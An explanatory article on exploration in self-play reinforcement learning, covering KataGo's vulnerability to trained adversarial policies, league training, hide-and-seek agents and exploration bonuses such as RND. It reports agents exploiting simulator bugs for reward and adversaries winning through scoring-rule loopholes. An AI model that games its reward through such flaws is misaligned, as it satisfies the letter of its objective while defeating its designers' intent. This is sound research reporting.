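In one endgame from the paper, White can give checkmate at once. The network assigns the mating move a probability of 68.7% and a harmless check 26.6%, so plain sampling would miss the mate almost one time in three. But the network also predicts a White win with near certainty, which lowers the temperature to 0.008, and the agent plays the mate practically every time. In a balanced opening position the temperature is 0.89, which is close to plain sampling. Decided games end sooner, and the agent spends more of its training on undecided positions.

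Miłosz and colleagues trained four versions of the agent, which differed in how they kept the policy from narrowing, each with the adaptive temperature and with a fixed temperature of 1. Ratings were higher with the adaptive temperature in two versions (by 10 and 7 Elo) and lower in the other two (by 5 and 12). Each rating has a margin of about 8 Elo either way and comes from a single training run, so these differences could be chance.

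The effect is clearer in the version with a reward for entropy. With an entropy weight of 0.01, the agent ended 119 Elo below the network it started from when the temperature was fixed, but only 6 below when the temperature was adaptive. The adaptive rule seems to have prevented most of the harm from rewarding entropy too strongly.

But it relies on the network's own confidence. If the network wrongly rates a position as decided, the agent stops exploring where it still has something to learn. RGSC is safer here because it picks positions where the result contradicted the network's estimate.

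### Learning from very random games

Liu and Wang (2026) found in *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay* that an agent can learn a good deal from games full of random moves. Their program, QZero, trains without search. A single network estimates the value Q of every move, and throughout the game the agent samples each move with probability proportional to exp(Q/α).

Here α is the temperature, which Liu and Wang set to 0.081. At this setting, a move rated 0.19 below the best one is a tenth as likely to be played, on a scale where a win is worth more than 5. Many moves in Go are nearly equal in value, so the training games look highly random. After five months on seven graphics processors, QZero still reached 5 dan on an online Go server, where it played its top-rated move each time. Liu and Wang estimate that this rank corresponds to 2,000 to 2,100 Elo, compared with 3,055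 for AlphaGo Zero's network without search.

Random moves distort QZero's training targets less than AlphaZero's. After a warm-up phase on real game results, QZero stops training on the final result and computes the target for each move from the network's estimates for the possible replies, so a blunder fifty moves later doesn't change it. But errors in those estimates pass into the targets. Without the warm-up, training failed in all three attempts.

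Liu and Wang did not tune the temperature, but they recommend finding a good value by experiment before the main training run. They argue that too small a value wastes resources on repeating what the agent already knows, and that too large a value adds so much noise that it hides the learning signal. They base this on an analogy with human learning, and no experiment in the paper tests it. They had also planned to lower the temperature as the policy neared its best, but QZero was still improving steadily and they left the temperature unchanged.

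### Opponents as a source of variety

In all the methods so far, both sides use the same network and share its tendencies. A different opponent can play its best and still lead the agent into unfamiliar positions, so the results of these games are a better guide to good play than the results of games with random moves.

The easiest way to get a different opponent is to use an earlier version of the agent. OpenAI Five, a program for the team video game Dota 2, played 80% of its training games against its current self and 20% against past versions (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2019). Playing past versions keeps the agent from cycling through strategies, such as from rock to paper to scissors and back, but the agent only faces strategies it has already used. QZero uses past versions only to measure progress.

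AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, added opponents whose purpose was to find new weaknesses. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues describe it in *Grandmaster Level in StarCraft II Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019). They trained a league of agents and regularly saved frozen copies, which stayed in the league as opponents. It had three kinds of agent:

- Main agents were meant to become strong against everyone. They played 35% of their games against themselves and half against past members of the league, more often against those that beat them. The remaining 15% were mostly against past opponents that they had begun to lose to again.
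- Main exploiters trained to beat the current main agents. They didn't have to be good all-round players, so an odd surprise attack was enough if the main agents had no answer to it.
- League exploiters trained against all the past members, to find weaknesses that the whole league shared.

Once an exploiter had found such an attack, its frozen copy kept using it against the main agents until they learned to defend against it. Random moves might have taken a very long time to produce the same attack, because a surprise attack takes many coordinated steps in a row. AlphaStar reached grandmaster level and ranked above 99.8% of active human players, but it also learned from human games, so the league alone doesn't explain that result. An exploiter can miss a weakness that never comes up in its own training. AlphaZero had no exploiters, and researchers later found blind spots in similarly trained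 Go programs by training opponents specifically to beat them.

In *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues proposed a more general scheme, policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which builds a population of policies by repeating four steps.

1. Play the policies in the population against one another and record the average results in a table.
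2. Calculate from the table how often to use each policy as an opponent, for example by finding an equilibrium, a mixture that no policy in the population can beat.
3. Train a new policy against opponents drawn in those proportions.
4. Add the new policy to the population.

Suppose the population for rock-paper-scissors starts with only "always rock". The best response is "always paper", which is added to the population. The equilibrium between the two is to play paper every time, so the next policy added is "always scissors". The equilibrium among all three is to play each a third of the time. No new policy can beat that, so the process stops. If the rule in step 2 puts all the weight on the newest policy, PSRO becomes training against the latest version, and the cycle returns. If the rule weights all policies equally, PSRO becomes training against all past versions.

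PSRO trains each new policy to beat the current mixture of opponents, so the population widens without random moves. This variety takes computing time, because each round trains a new agent and the table of results grows with the square of the population, from 45 pairings for 10 policies to 4,950 for 100. In a large game, step 3 finds only an approximate best response, so a round that brings no improvement doesn't prove that no better strategy exists.

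## What goes wrong when self-play explores too little or too freely?

Researchers can also find out what a program's self-play missed by training an opponent against the finished program. Wang, Gleave and colleagues did this to KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023). Their opponent loses to most amateurs, but it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo running at superhuman settings.

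### An opponent that wins by playing badly

Wang and colleagues froze KataGo's network and trained an adversary to play against it. The adversary started with random parameters and learned much as KataGo had, with two changes. It trained only on its own moves, so that it would learn to beat KataGo rather than imitate it, and its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Ordinary self-play search uses the same network for both players, so it can't plan to exploit a mistake that only the opponent would make.

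An untrained network loses almost every game against KataGo and learns little from the results, so the adversary first trained against an early version of KataGo that played without search. Once it was winning often enough, it moved on to later versions, and then to versions that searched more.

The first attack the adversary found depends on how computers score Go. Under the Tromp-Taylor rules, which KataGo used, every stone on the board at the end counts as alive. The adversary secured one corner and scattered some hopeless stones across the much larger area that KataGo controlled. KataGo passed as if the game were over, the adversary passed too, and the game ended. Because the hopeless stones counted as alive, KataGo lost the points for its area and the adversary won with its corner. This passing attack beat KataGo without search in 99.9% of games. Training the adversary took 0.13% of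 the computing used to train KataGo.

Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, objected that people normally remove dead stones before counting, and that KataGo had won under that method. In an online reply, Wang called the attack a genuine exploit because KataGo's network had made a mistake it "was trained to avoid", though he agreed that more search would fix it. The objection is fair about human Go, but it doesn't apply to the next attack.

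Wang and colleagues changed KataGo so that it could not pass while passing might still affect the result. The adversary using the passing attack then lost all 1,000 of its games. When they repeated the training, the adversary learned the cyclic attack, which does not depend on scoring. The adversary builds a small group of stones and lets KataGo surround it with a ring. It then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it by filling its liberties, the empty points next to it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and its estimate often doesn't reflect the danger until one move before the capture.

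With 4,096 search simulations per move, KataGo is much stronger than the best humans, but it lost 97.3% of 1,000 games to the cyclic attack. It still lost 72% of 50 games with ten million simulations per move, which take more than an hour even on expensive home hardware. The adversary used only 600 simulations per move. Finding the attack took substantial computing, about 14% of what was used to train KataGo.

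People can copy the adversary's attack. A strong Go player who co-wrote the paper studied the adversary's games and then, without help from a computer, won more than 90% of his own against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a handicap with which a human professional would be practically certain to beat anyone. Other players have since used cyclic attacks against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, FineArt and Sai. The adversary itself won only 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, partly because it kept predicting the replies KataGo would make. The programs share the weakness, but exploiting it may take different moves against each one.

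### Three defences

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which a cyclic attack was under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against KataGo at 32 simulations. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of 400 games against KataGo at 4,096 simulations.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence on later KataGo networks with more than twice as much of the special training, and introduced two more defences.

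In one experiment, researchers ran an arms race for nine rounds. In each round, they trained KataGo against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. When they trained KataGo, 18% of the games were against the adversary and the rest were self-play.

The other was a vision transformer, which Tseng and colleagues used in place of KataGo's mainly convolutional network. In a convolutional network, each point on the board exchanges information with its neighbours, layer after layer, whereas a vision transformer lets any point draw on any other directly. They trained the new program on its own games and estimate that it plays at the level of the best humans with 32,768 simulations per move.

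| Defence | Attack | Simulations per move by the defender | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Special starting positions, December 2023 network | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| Same network | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| Special starting positions, May 2024 network | Cyclic, with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Arms race | New cyclic attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Arms race | Same attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Arms race | Cyclic attacker from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
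| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

Each version of KataGo in the arms race learned to beat the adversary it had trained against, usually in more than 95% of games, but lost to the next adversary. More search by the defender usually helps. *Beyond the Board*, the team's own summary, reports that the attacker's 65% win rate in the second row fell to 27% when the defender used 65,536 simulations. The new attacker in the arms race was weaker at 4,096 simulations partly because it had less than 5% of the defender's computing, while the last-round attacker had 26%.

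In the gift attack, which is not cyclic, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then needs to capture one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, the attack requires greater precision as KataGo searches more, and people find it hard to learn.

Later work has made the attacks harder but has not stopped them. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, a 2025 conference paper by Ju, Wu and colleagues, describes a network that combines convolutional and transformer layers. Over 24 of the adversary's games, this network cut what the paper calls the attack probability from 70% to 24%. The test used existing games, so a new attacker trained against the network might well do better. In *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, a Go Magic interview,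 Wu said that KataGo now judges the vast majority of the formerly misjudged positions correctly, but that nobody knows how to make a network reliable in all of them.

KataGo has since adopted transformers too. *Transformers are here*, an announcement from the Go analysis service AI Sensei, reports that KataGo now misreads complicated fights less often. That is encouraging, but the program Tseng and colleagues built also used a transformer, and it lost 78% of its games to an attacker trained to beat it.

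Both Go teams also recommend trying another possible defence, training against a population of opponents, but evidence from another two-player task is discouraging. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes freezing trained agents and training an exploiter against each. Against agents that had learned independently, the exploiters won 96% of the time on one side and 91% on the other. Against agents from a league, they won 94% of the time on both sides. They eventually beat every method in the comparison more than half the time.

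Finding the attacks takes the most computing. In the arms race, training the adversaries took 18 times as much as training the defenders. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* describes an approach called MADRID that needs less computing. It searches for situations that an agent handles badly, and it doesn't train an opponent to find them.

### Missing exploration or poor generalisation?

Self-play may have produced too few rings for KataGo to learn from, or KataGo's network may have learned a rule from ordinary groups that doesn't carry over to rings. If the shortage of rings is the main problem, more varied training games should solve it. If generalisation is the main problem, those games would teach the network to judge one kind of ring correctly, but it would still misjudge others.

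Wu's estimates support the first explanation. In *Go has been un-solved*, an online discussion, he estimated that large rings in danger of capture arise naturally in probably less than 0.1% of games. KataGo's training then started a few tenths of a percent of games from such positions. After two months, this small amount of extra data had dramatically changed KataGo's judgement of many of them, and its judgement was still improving.

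Another old weakness supports this. The "flying dagger" is a very complicated opening sequence that earlier Go programs misplayed, and KataGo's developers had corrected this with hand-made training positions. Tseng and colleagues trained their transformer without those positions. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the weakness seems to have returned when the professional Ryan Li played the sequence against the transformer.

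*Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games* (2026) isolates the effect of too little exploration in two small card games, Kuhn poker and Goofspiel. It adds a grid that each player must walk across to a particular square to choose an action, so a beginner rarely reaches some of the choices. In the plain versions, self-play reached low exploitability (how much a policy loses to the opponent that plays best against it). Self-play did worse as the walk grew longer, and it failed entirely in Goofspiel with the longest walk. The strategy of the card game stayed the same, so the failure must come from missing exploration. Exploitability stayed much lower when some training games started from positions where the squares were easy to reach, but starting every training game from chosen positions biased the strategies in some of the games tested.

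The arms race is the best evidence for poor generalisation. During it, KataGo played 18% of its games against cyclic attackers, more than 200 times the share of special positions its developers had first used. New attackers still beat it with slightly different rings, which varied in size, location and the shape of the small group inside. A human who knows the trick can defend against all of them about equally well.

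Wu also found that KataGo's error depended on the surrounding stones forming a connected ring. When he edited a misjudged position to break the ring, KataGo judged it correctly, even if the group inside was still surrounded. He suggested that the network counts liberties by passing totals from stone to stone. This works for a chain with branches, but in a ring the totals can circulate, so the network counts the same liberties several times. Because such shapes are rare, training would put little pressure on a convolutional network to learn a more complicated method.

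Wu was more than 70% confident in the general idea, but said he couldn't predict whether a transformer would do better. The experiment by Tseng and colleagues rules out convolution as the sole cause, but is consistent with a broader version of Wu's theory, in which a network learns whatever shortcut works in nearly all its training games.

The gift attack uses a shape that KataGo has encountered often, but very rarely in the one order of moves that makes it dangerous. In the discussion of *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer explained that the shape is fairly common in real games, where the repetition rule almost never matters. KataGo receives the rule as part of its input, but in these positions its predictions stay the same whichever form of the rule applies.

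Lan and colleagues found that KataGo could misjudge positions even without facing an unfamiliar strategy. They took positions from AlphaGo Zero's own games and added two stones that did not affect the outcome. In 58% of the games, they could make KataGo, at 50 simulations per move, choose a losing move that it had not chosen before. In one example, the right move's prior became so small that the search did not find the move, which is the failure of PUCT that root noise is meant to prevent. Wang and colleagues considered these positions unrealistic because the move history implies that KataGo itself has just played a pointless move. Even so, a player that understands the position well should not switch to a losing move because of this.

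Ju and colleagues trained their full-board Go networks on the same million human games instead of self-play. The ordinary convolutional network was vulnerable to the cyclic attack, and the mixed network was much less so. The weakness can therefore arise without self-play, and the design of the network matters. But large rings are rare in human games too, so this doesn't show that either network would have failed if it had trained on plenty of examples.

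Both explanations are probably right, and they depend on each other. A network that generalised as people do might need to see only a few rings, while KataGo's seems to need examples of each kind. Rings can differ in their size, their liberties and the groups inside and outside them, among other things, so there are far too many combinations for training to cover. In the Go Magic interview, Wu describes a similar experience on the 9×9 board, where he trained KataGo for months on a wider range of positions, including ones it had misjudged. Its play improved a lot, but many evaluations remained doubtful.

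A higher temperature or more root noise probably would not have exposed the weakness either, because capturing a large ring takes many coordinated moves. Tseng and colleagues suspect that playing only an equally strong opponent that chooses moves the same way discourages exploration. An opponent rewarded for finding KataGo's particular mistakes found this one, and the arms race suggests that KataGo would need to play many such opponents.

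### Partners with private conventions

Self-play can also leave an agent unable to cooperate with anyone but its own copies. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a game in which two players each choose one of ten levers without communicating, and score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Self-play settles on one of the nine, and which one depends on chance early in training. Two agents from separate training runs therefore match about one time in nine and score 0.11 on average. If both had chosen the tenth lever, they would have scored 0.9 every time.

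The same thing happens in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. They give a limited number of hints about colours and numbers, and score up to 25 points by playing cards in the right order. A pair of agents might settle on a code in which a hint about red means "play your newest card" and a hint about yellow means "discard your oldest". Strong self-play agents averaged about 24 points with their training partners, but fewer than 3 with agents from other runs of the same program.

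More random moves would probably not help here, because each pair already plays almost perfectly and a player who drops the shared code immediately lowers the score. Other-Play changes the partner instead. In Hanabi, it shuffles the colour names between the two players during training, so one player's red may be the other's blue. A code based on particular colours then stops working, but a more natural convention, such as hinting at cards that are ready to play, still works. Other-Play agents trained with an additional task averaged about 22 points when paired with agents from separate runs. In a small test with 20 people, Other-Play agents averaged about 16 points with human partners, compared with about 9 for ordinary self-play agents. The method requires designers to know in advance which features of a game are interchangeable, which is easy for card colours but much harder for most real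 tasks.

Training an adversary to expose such weaknesses is also harder in a cooperative game, because an adversarial partner can always ruin the score by not cooperating. In a coin-collecting game in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025), every agent scored zero against an ordinary adversary, which collected no coins. The paper's method, which requires the adversary to play in a way that would make sense with some partner, found real weaknesses without sabotage.

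### Hide-and-seek

Wide exploration can find flaws in the game as well as in the opponent. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI give a well-known example in *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019). They used self-play to train a team of hiders and a team of seekers in a simulated world with boxes, ramps and movable walls. The hiders earned +1 at each moment when the seekers could see none of them and −1 otherwise, and the seekers earned the opposite. At the start of each game, the hiders had time to prepare while the seekers could not move. Agents could push objects and lock them in place, but earned nothing directly for doing so.

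The teams went through six stages:

1. The seekers learned to chase and the hiders to run away.
2. After about 25 million games, the hiders built shelters from boxes and walls and locked them.
3. About 75 million games later, the seekers learned to climb over the walls with a ramp.
4. Another 10 million games later, the hiders learned to move the ramps out of reach and lock them before the seekers could move.
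5. After about 380 million games in all, the seekers learned to climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter.
6. The hiders learned to lock every box before they built their shelter.

Baker and colleagues had expected stage 4 to be the last. The box ride works because the simulator lets agents push themselves along even when they are off the ground, so a seeker holding the box beneath it moves the box too. Nobody had intended this as a way to travel. In other games, hiders pushed ramps out of the playing area by exploiting how the simulator handles contact, and seekers ran a ramp into a wall at an angle that launched them into the air.

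These tricks are rewarded just as good strategies are, because the reward depends only on who sees whom. A seeker that looks over a wall from a ramp gets the same reward as one that looks over it from a moving box. For the agents, the rules are whatever the simulator's code does, including its mistakes. With wider exploration, agents reach more of the situations that the designers never thought to test, where undiscovered mistakes are most likely to remain. The passing attack on KataGo similarly exploited a scoring rule that differs from the way people count.

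Competition adds to the pressure to exploit flaws in the simulation. Once the hiders had locked the ramps, the seekers' usual strategy stopped earning anything, so any new way over the wall became valuable, whether or not it made physical sense. Opponents can also learn to counter these exploits, as the hiders eventually did with the box ride. But they can do so only if the game allows a counter, and they have no reason to if the flaw benefits both sides. Baker and colleagues had to deal with some of the flaws themselves. For example, they penalised agents that left the playing area, because hiders sometimes took a box and ran away with it forever.

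### Moves 37 and 78

A strange move can also be a very good one. In the second game of its match against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played its 37th move on the fifth line from the edge, where professionals rarely play at that stage. Some commentators at first thought it was a mistake, but the stone helped AlphaGo across a large part of the board, and AlphaGo won the game. *In Two Moves, AlphaGo and Lee Sedol Redefined the Future* (Metz, 2016) reports that AlphaGo had estimated a one in 10,000 chance that a human would play there. It had learned that estimate from human games, but its search and its training against itself led it to choose the move anyway.

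A limit that ruled out everything people almost never do would have ruled out both move 37 and the box ride. The two differ in whether the result holds outside training. AlphaGo trained on the same game it played against Lee, so a move that was good in training was also good in the match, whereas riding a box works only in a simulator with the same flaw.

Two games later, Lee won with move 78, which AlphaGo had also given about a one in 10,000 chance of being played. AlphaGo replied badly, and Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, said that it did not detect its mistake until about move 87.

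## How large should an exploration bonus be, and how can it be capped?

Random moves are unlikely to produce a long plan such as the cyclic attack on KataGo. An exploration bonus can help if it gives the agent extra reward for reaching situations it has rarely met. Because agents learn to collect reward over many steps, with a bonus they can learn a whole sequence of actions that leads somewhere new. But the bonus also gives the agent a second goal, and if it is too large, the agent may neglect its original goal.

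### Counting visits

In a small problem the agent can simply count. The usual bonus for taking action a in state x is

β / √N(x,a)

where N(x,a) is the number of times the agent has done this before and β is a constant. With β = 1, the bonus is 1 after one visit, 0.5 after four and 0.1 after a hundred. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, cite a method that Strehl and Littman published in 2008, which calculates the value of a state as

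V(x) = max over a of [ R(x,a) + γ · E V(x′) + β / √N(x,a) ]

R(x,a) is the average reward so far and E V(x′) is the expected value of the next state. The discount factor γ, which is just below 1, makes distant rewards count slightly less.

The value of the next state includes the bonuses reachable from it, so a familiar action becomes attractive if it leads towards unfamiliar ones. Suppose an untried door with a bonus of 1 lies ten familiar steps away. With γ = 0.99, the door adds about 0.90 to the value of the first step towards it. By comparison, an agent that chose at random between left and right would take all ten steps in the correct direction once in 1,024 attempts on average.

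This bonus, like UCB1's, shrinks at the same rate as the likely error of an average. A bonus of β/N would shrink faster, falling to a hundredth of β after 100 visits. Bellemare and colleagues report that Kolter and Ng proved in 2009 that a bonus that shrinks this fast cannot guarantee near-optimal behaviour, however large β is.

### Where the constant comes from

The constant β sets how wide a confidence bound the bonus represents. Suppose outcomes lie between 0 and H. By Hoeffding's inequality, the average of N independent outcomes differs from the true average by more than ε with a probability of at most 2 exp(−2Nε²/H²). Setting this probability to a chosen δ and solving for ε gives

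ε = H √(ln(2/δ) / 2) / √N

so β is H √(ln(2/δ) / 2). With H = 1, a 5% chance of error requires a β of 1.36, and a chance of one in a million requires 2.69. Much greater certainty therefore only doubles the bonus.

A learning agent needs the bound to hold for every state and action at once, throughout training. UCBVI, a method from *Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (2017), achieves this in problems small enough to count. It estimates from the counts where each action leads, works backwards from the last step of an episode to compute values with a bonus added at each step, and plays the action with the highest total. Drago, Mussi and Metelli (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of UCBVI*, reworked the proof and arrived at a bonus of

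2HL / √N, with L = ln(5HSAT/δ)

for S states, A actions, episodes of H steps and T steps of training in all. More states and actions mean more estimates that could be wrong, but doubling their number adds only 0.7 to L.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the agent's regret then grows roughly as √T, so four times as much training doubles the total regret and halves the average per step. A second version of UCBVI computes its bonus from the variance of the values of the states that may follow an action. After enough training, its regret matches the best achievable in the worst case, apart from logarithmic factors. The survey *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) still presents both bonuses. *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* (2018) proves the same √T growth for a simpler learner that updates its values directly, without estimating where actions lead.

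A bonus with such a guarantee can be very large. One of the test problems that Drago and colleagues used has three states, three actions, episodes of five steps and 100,000 episodes. If δ is 5%, L is 21.5 and the bonus is 215/√N. An agent can earn at most 5 per episode, and the bonus exceeds that maximum until the agent has taken an action about 1,850 times in the same state. In the experiments, the regret curve for the original version of this bonus, which is even larger, began to flatten only after about a million episodes.

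Drago and colleagues also tested a tighter variance-based bonus on RiverSwim, a standard problem in which a swimmer must keep going against the current to reach the reward. The bonus's main term was smaller by a factor of √2, and cumulative regret fell by a factor of 1.87. Both the original and the tighter bonus come with a proof, so the proof alone doesn't show which is better, and practitioners therefore tune β. If they set it below what the proof allows, they lose the guarantee, and a few unlucky early results can then make the agent permanently stop trying a good action.

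### Novelty without counts

Counting visits fails in large problems because almost every state is new. Most Go positions after the opening occur only once in a training run, so a count-based bonus would be the same for nearly all of them.

Bellemare and colleagues replaced the count with an estimate from a density model, a program that learns how probable each game screen is. Let ρ be the probability that the model gives a screen before training on it, and ρ′ the probability just after. The pseudo-count is

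ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

If seeing a screen once more raises the probability the model assigns to it from 1% to 1.98%, the pseudo-count is 1. If the probability rises only to 1.01%, the pseudo-count is about 99, because the model had little left to learn. A screen the agent has never seen can have a pseudo-count above zero if it resembles earlier ones.

Bellemare and colleagues tested pseudo-counts on Freeway, an Atari game in which a chicken crosses a road. The pseudo-count for reaching the far side was almost zero the first time and then grew roughly in line with the real count. But it remained only a fraction of the real count, and that fraction was different for the starting point. A bonus coefficient β derived from true counts therefore can't be applied directly to pseudo-counts. They chose their β, 0.05, by trying a few values. *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017)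 adds that the theory requires the density model to learn more slowly over time.

The bonus made the most difference in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with 24 rooms on its first level, many traps and few rewards. Most earlier agents scored close to zero. With the bonus, the agent learned to travel through 15 rooms within 50 million frames of training.

Random network distillation (RND), described in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018), uses two neural networks and needs no density model. The first network has fixed random parameters and turns each screen into a list of numbers. The second learns to predict those numbers for the screens the agent visits. Its squared prediction error is the bonus, which is small for familiar kinds of screen and large for unfamiliar ones. To check this, Burda and colleagues trained the second network on many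 handwritten zeros and a varying number of images of another digit. The more images of that other digit it was trained on, the smaller its error on new ones.

Prediction errors have no natural scale, so Burda and colleagues divide the bonus by a running estimate of how much the total bonus varies. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent found more than half the rooms with the bonus alone, and often found 22 rooms when it also received the task reward.

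RND rarely solved the last part of the level, where the agent has to save two keys for the final doors instead of using them on nearer doors that give an immediate reward. Burda and colleagues conclude that RND handles short-term choices but not plans that need coordinated decisions over a long time. It would probably struggle with a long surround in Go for the same reason.

*Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) describes two further drawbacks. The result depends on how the designer sets up the random network, and the bonus fades as the second network learns to generalise. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) proposes a successor in which the second network predicts random samples rather than fixed numbers, to make the bonus more consistent. Its analysis assumes that the samples for different states are independent, which isn't quite true when a neural network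 produces them.

### Static on a television

If an agent earns a bonus for failing to predict what it will see next, a television showing static is an endless source of reward, because static stays unpredictable however long the agent watches. Burda and colleagues saw this problem in Montezuma's Revenge. They ran the game so that it sometimes repeated the agent's last action at random, and gave one agent a bonus for errors in predicting the next screen. Near a doorway, a random repeat could determine which room that agent saw next, and it ended up going back and forth between two rooms.

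| Game | No bonus | Bonus for errors about the next screen | RND | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,497 | 400 | 8,152 | 4,753 |
| Private Eye | 105 | 33 | 8,666 | 69,571 |
| Venture | 0 | 1,712 | 1,859 | 1,188 |
| Gravitar | 3,426 | 3,371 | 3,906 | 3,351 |
| Solaris | 3,387 | 3,246 | 3,282 | 12,327 |
| Pitfall! | 0 | 0 | −3 | 6,464 |

RND avoids the doorway trap because it makes predictions about the current screen, for which the correct answer is fixed. Scenery that keeps changing at random can still attract an RND agent. In *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022) built a small map with a goal at the top and a corridor at the bottom, where coloured dots appeared in new places each episode. The dots kept the RND bonus high throughout training, and the agent explored the corridor instead of going to the goal.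 It earned less task reward than an agent with no bonus.

In self-play, the opponent could cause the same problem as the television. The best strategy in rock-paper-scissors, for example, is to choose at random, so a bonus for mispredicting the opponent's next move would never fade against a good player.

### When the bonus outweighs the task

Even without randomness, novelty can be easier to collect than task reward. Chen and colleagues compared agents with and without an RND bonus on 61 Atari games. The agent with the bonus had a 49% chance of scoring higher, so the bonus made no difference overall. It greatly improved scores in Montezuma's Revenge but lowered them in games such as James Bond. Chen and colleagues note that *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019) had already found no consistent advantage for exploration bonuses over occasional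 random actions.

Tuning a single bonus weight for all games doesn't solve this. Chen and colleagues found that making the bonus about as large as the task reward improved results in James Bond but worsened them in Yars' Revenge.

A novelty bonus can also draw an agent towards danger. Once the RND agent in Montezuma's Revenge had collected all the rewards it could reliably get, it often jumped back and forth over a moving skull or stepped between laser gates. Burda and colleagues suggest that such moments stay novel because they are hard to survive and therefore rare in the agent's experience. Such a bonus would be a poor choice for an agent that acts outside a simulator.

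### Restraining the bonus

The easiest way to limit an exploration bonus is a decay schedule, which reduces the bonus's weight as training goes on. Chen and colleagues found that a steady reduction did better than a fixed weight. But a schedule doesn't adjust to what the agent has found. In the game Carnival, their method increased exploration near the end of training, and the score jumped. Self-play seems likely to need late exploration too, because stronger opponents make new strategies worth trying.

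A cap limits how much the agent can gain from one step. UCBVI never lets an estimated value rise above the most that the agent could earn in the rest of the episode. Bellemare and colleagues add 0.01 to every pseudo-count to avoid dividing by zero, and this also keeps their bonus from exceeding 0.5. *Spatial Graph Attention and Curiosity-driven Policy for Antiviral Drug Discovery* (2021) rescales an RND bonus and cuts it off at a fixed maximum. Bonuses that are capped at each step can still add up to a large total. With a discount factor of 0.99, a bonus of 0.01 at every step adds up to 1, as much as winning a game immediately.

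Burda and colleagues estimate the future task reward and the future bonus separately, then add the two. This lets them use a discount factor of 0.999 for the task and 0.99 for the bonus. A task reward 1,000 steps away keeps 37% of its value, while a bonus at that distance keeps almost none. They also let the bonus estimate continue past the end of a game, so that the risk of losing a life doesn't deter the agent too much from exploring. If the task estimate did the same, the agent could collect an early reward, deliberately lose and repeat. Separating the estimates brought no benefit when both stopped at the end of the game. *When should agents explore?* (2021) also keeps a separate estimate for the bonus, so that its agent can pursue novelty during some stretches of play and the task during others.

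Chen and colleagues require instead that the bonus must not cost any task reward. Their method, EIPO, trains one policy on task reward alone and a second on

(1 + α) × task reward + bonus

The second policy should earn as much task reward as the best possible policy. Nobody knows how much that is, so EIPO uses the first policy as a stand-in. If the second policy earns less task reward than the first, α rises and the task gets more weight, and if it earns more, α falls. On the map with the coloured dots, α fell until the agent began to find the goal, and α later rose.

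EIPO had a 65% chance of outscoring the agent without a bonus and a 59% chance against the decay schedule. In games where RND helps, EIPO did at least as well as RND. Its advantage was less consistent with a different kind of bonus. The constraint applies to a policy's average task reward, so it does not rule out a single disastrous action during training.

Designers can also subtract the bonus instead of adding it. Suppose one action has averaged 0.6 over four attempts and another has averaged 0.5 over 400, with β = 0.5. Adding the bonus gives 0.85 and 0.525, so the agent tries the less familiar action. Subtracting it gives 0.35 and 0.475, so the agent keeps to the familiar one. An agent that always subtracts the bonus avoids actions that might turn out worse than their averages suggest, but it may never learn whether the first action is better.

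### Conservative bandits

An agent can add the bonus to its estimate to choose what to explore, and subtract it to check whether the risk is acceptable. Yifan Wu (not KataGo's developer), Shariff and colleagues worked this out for slot-machine problems in *Conservative Bandits* (2016). They imagine a company that wants to try new versions of its website without its revenue ever falling more than 10% below the usual level.

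One machine, or arm, is the baseline, with a known average reward of μ₀. The learner may lose at most a fraction α of what the baseline would have earned. After every round t, the average rewards of the arms it has chosen must satisfy

μ(1) + μ(2) + … + μ(t) ≥ (1 − α) μ₀ t

where μ(s) is the true average of the arm chosen in round s. The amount by which the left side exceeds the right is the budget. Each baseline round adds αμ₀ to it.

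Suppose the baseline earns 0.5 per round, the allowed loss is 10%, and an untried arm may yield 0. The learner must average at least 0.45 per round. Each baseline round adds 0.05 to the budget, and pulling the new arm once could use up 0.45.

| Round of the first exploratory pull | Total if the arm pays 0 | Required total | Allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.45 | No |
| 5 | 2.0 | 2.25 | No |
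| 9 | 4.0 | 4.05 | No |
| 10 | 4.5 | 4.5 | Yes |

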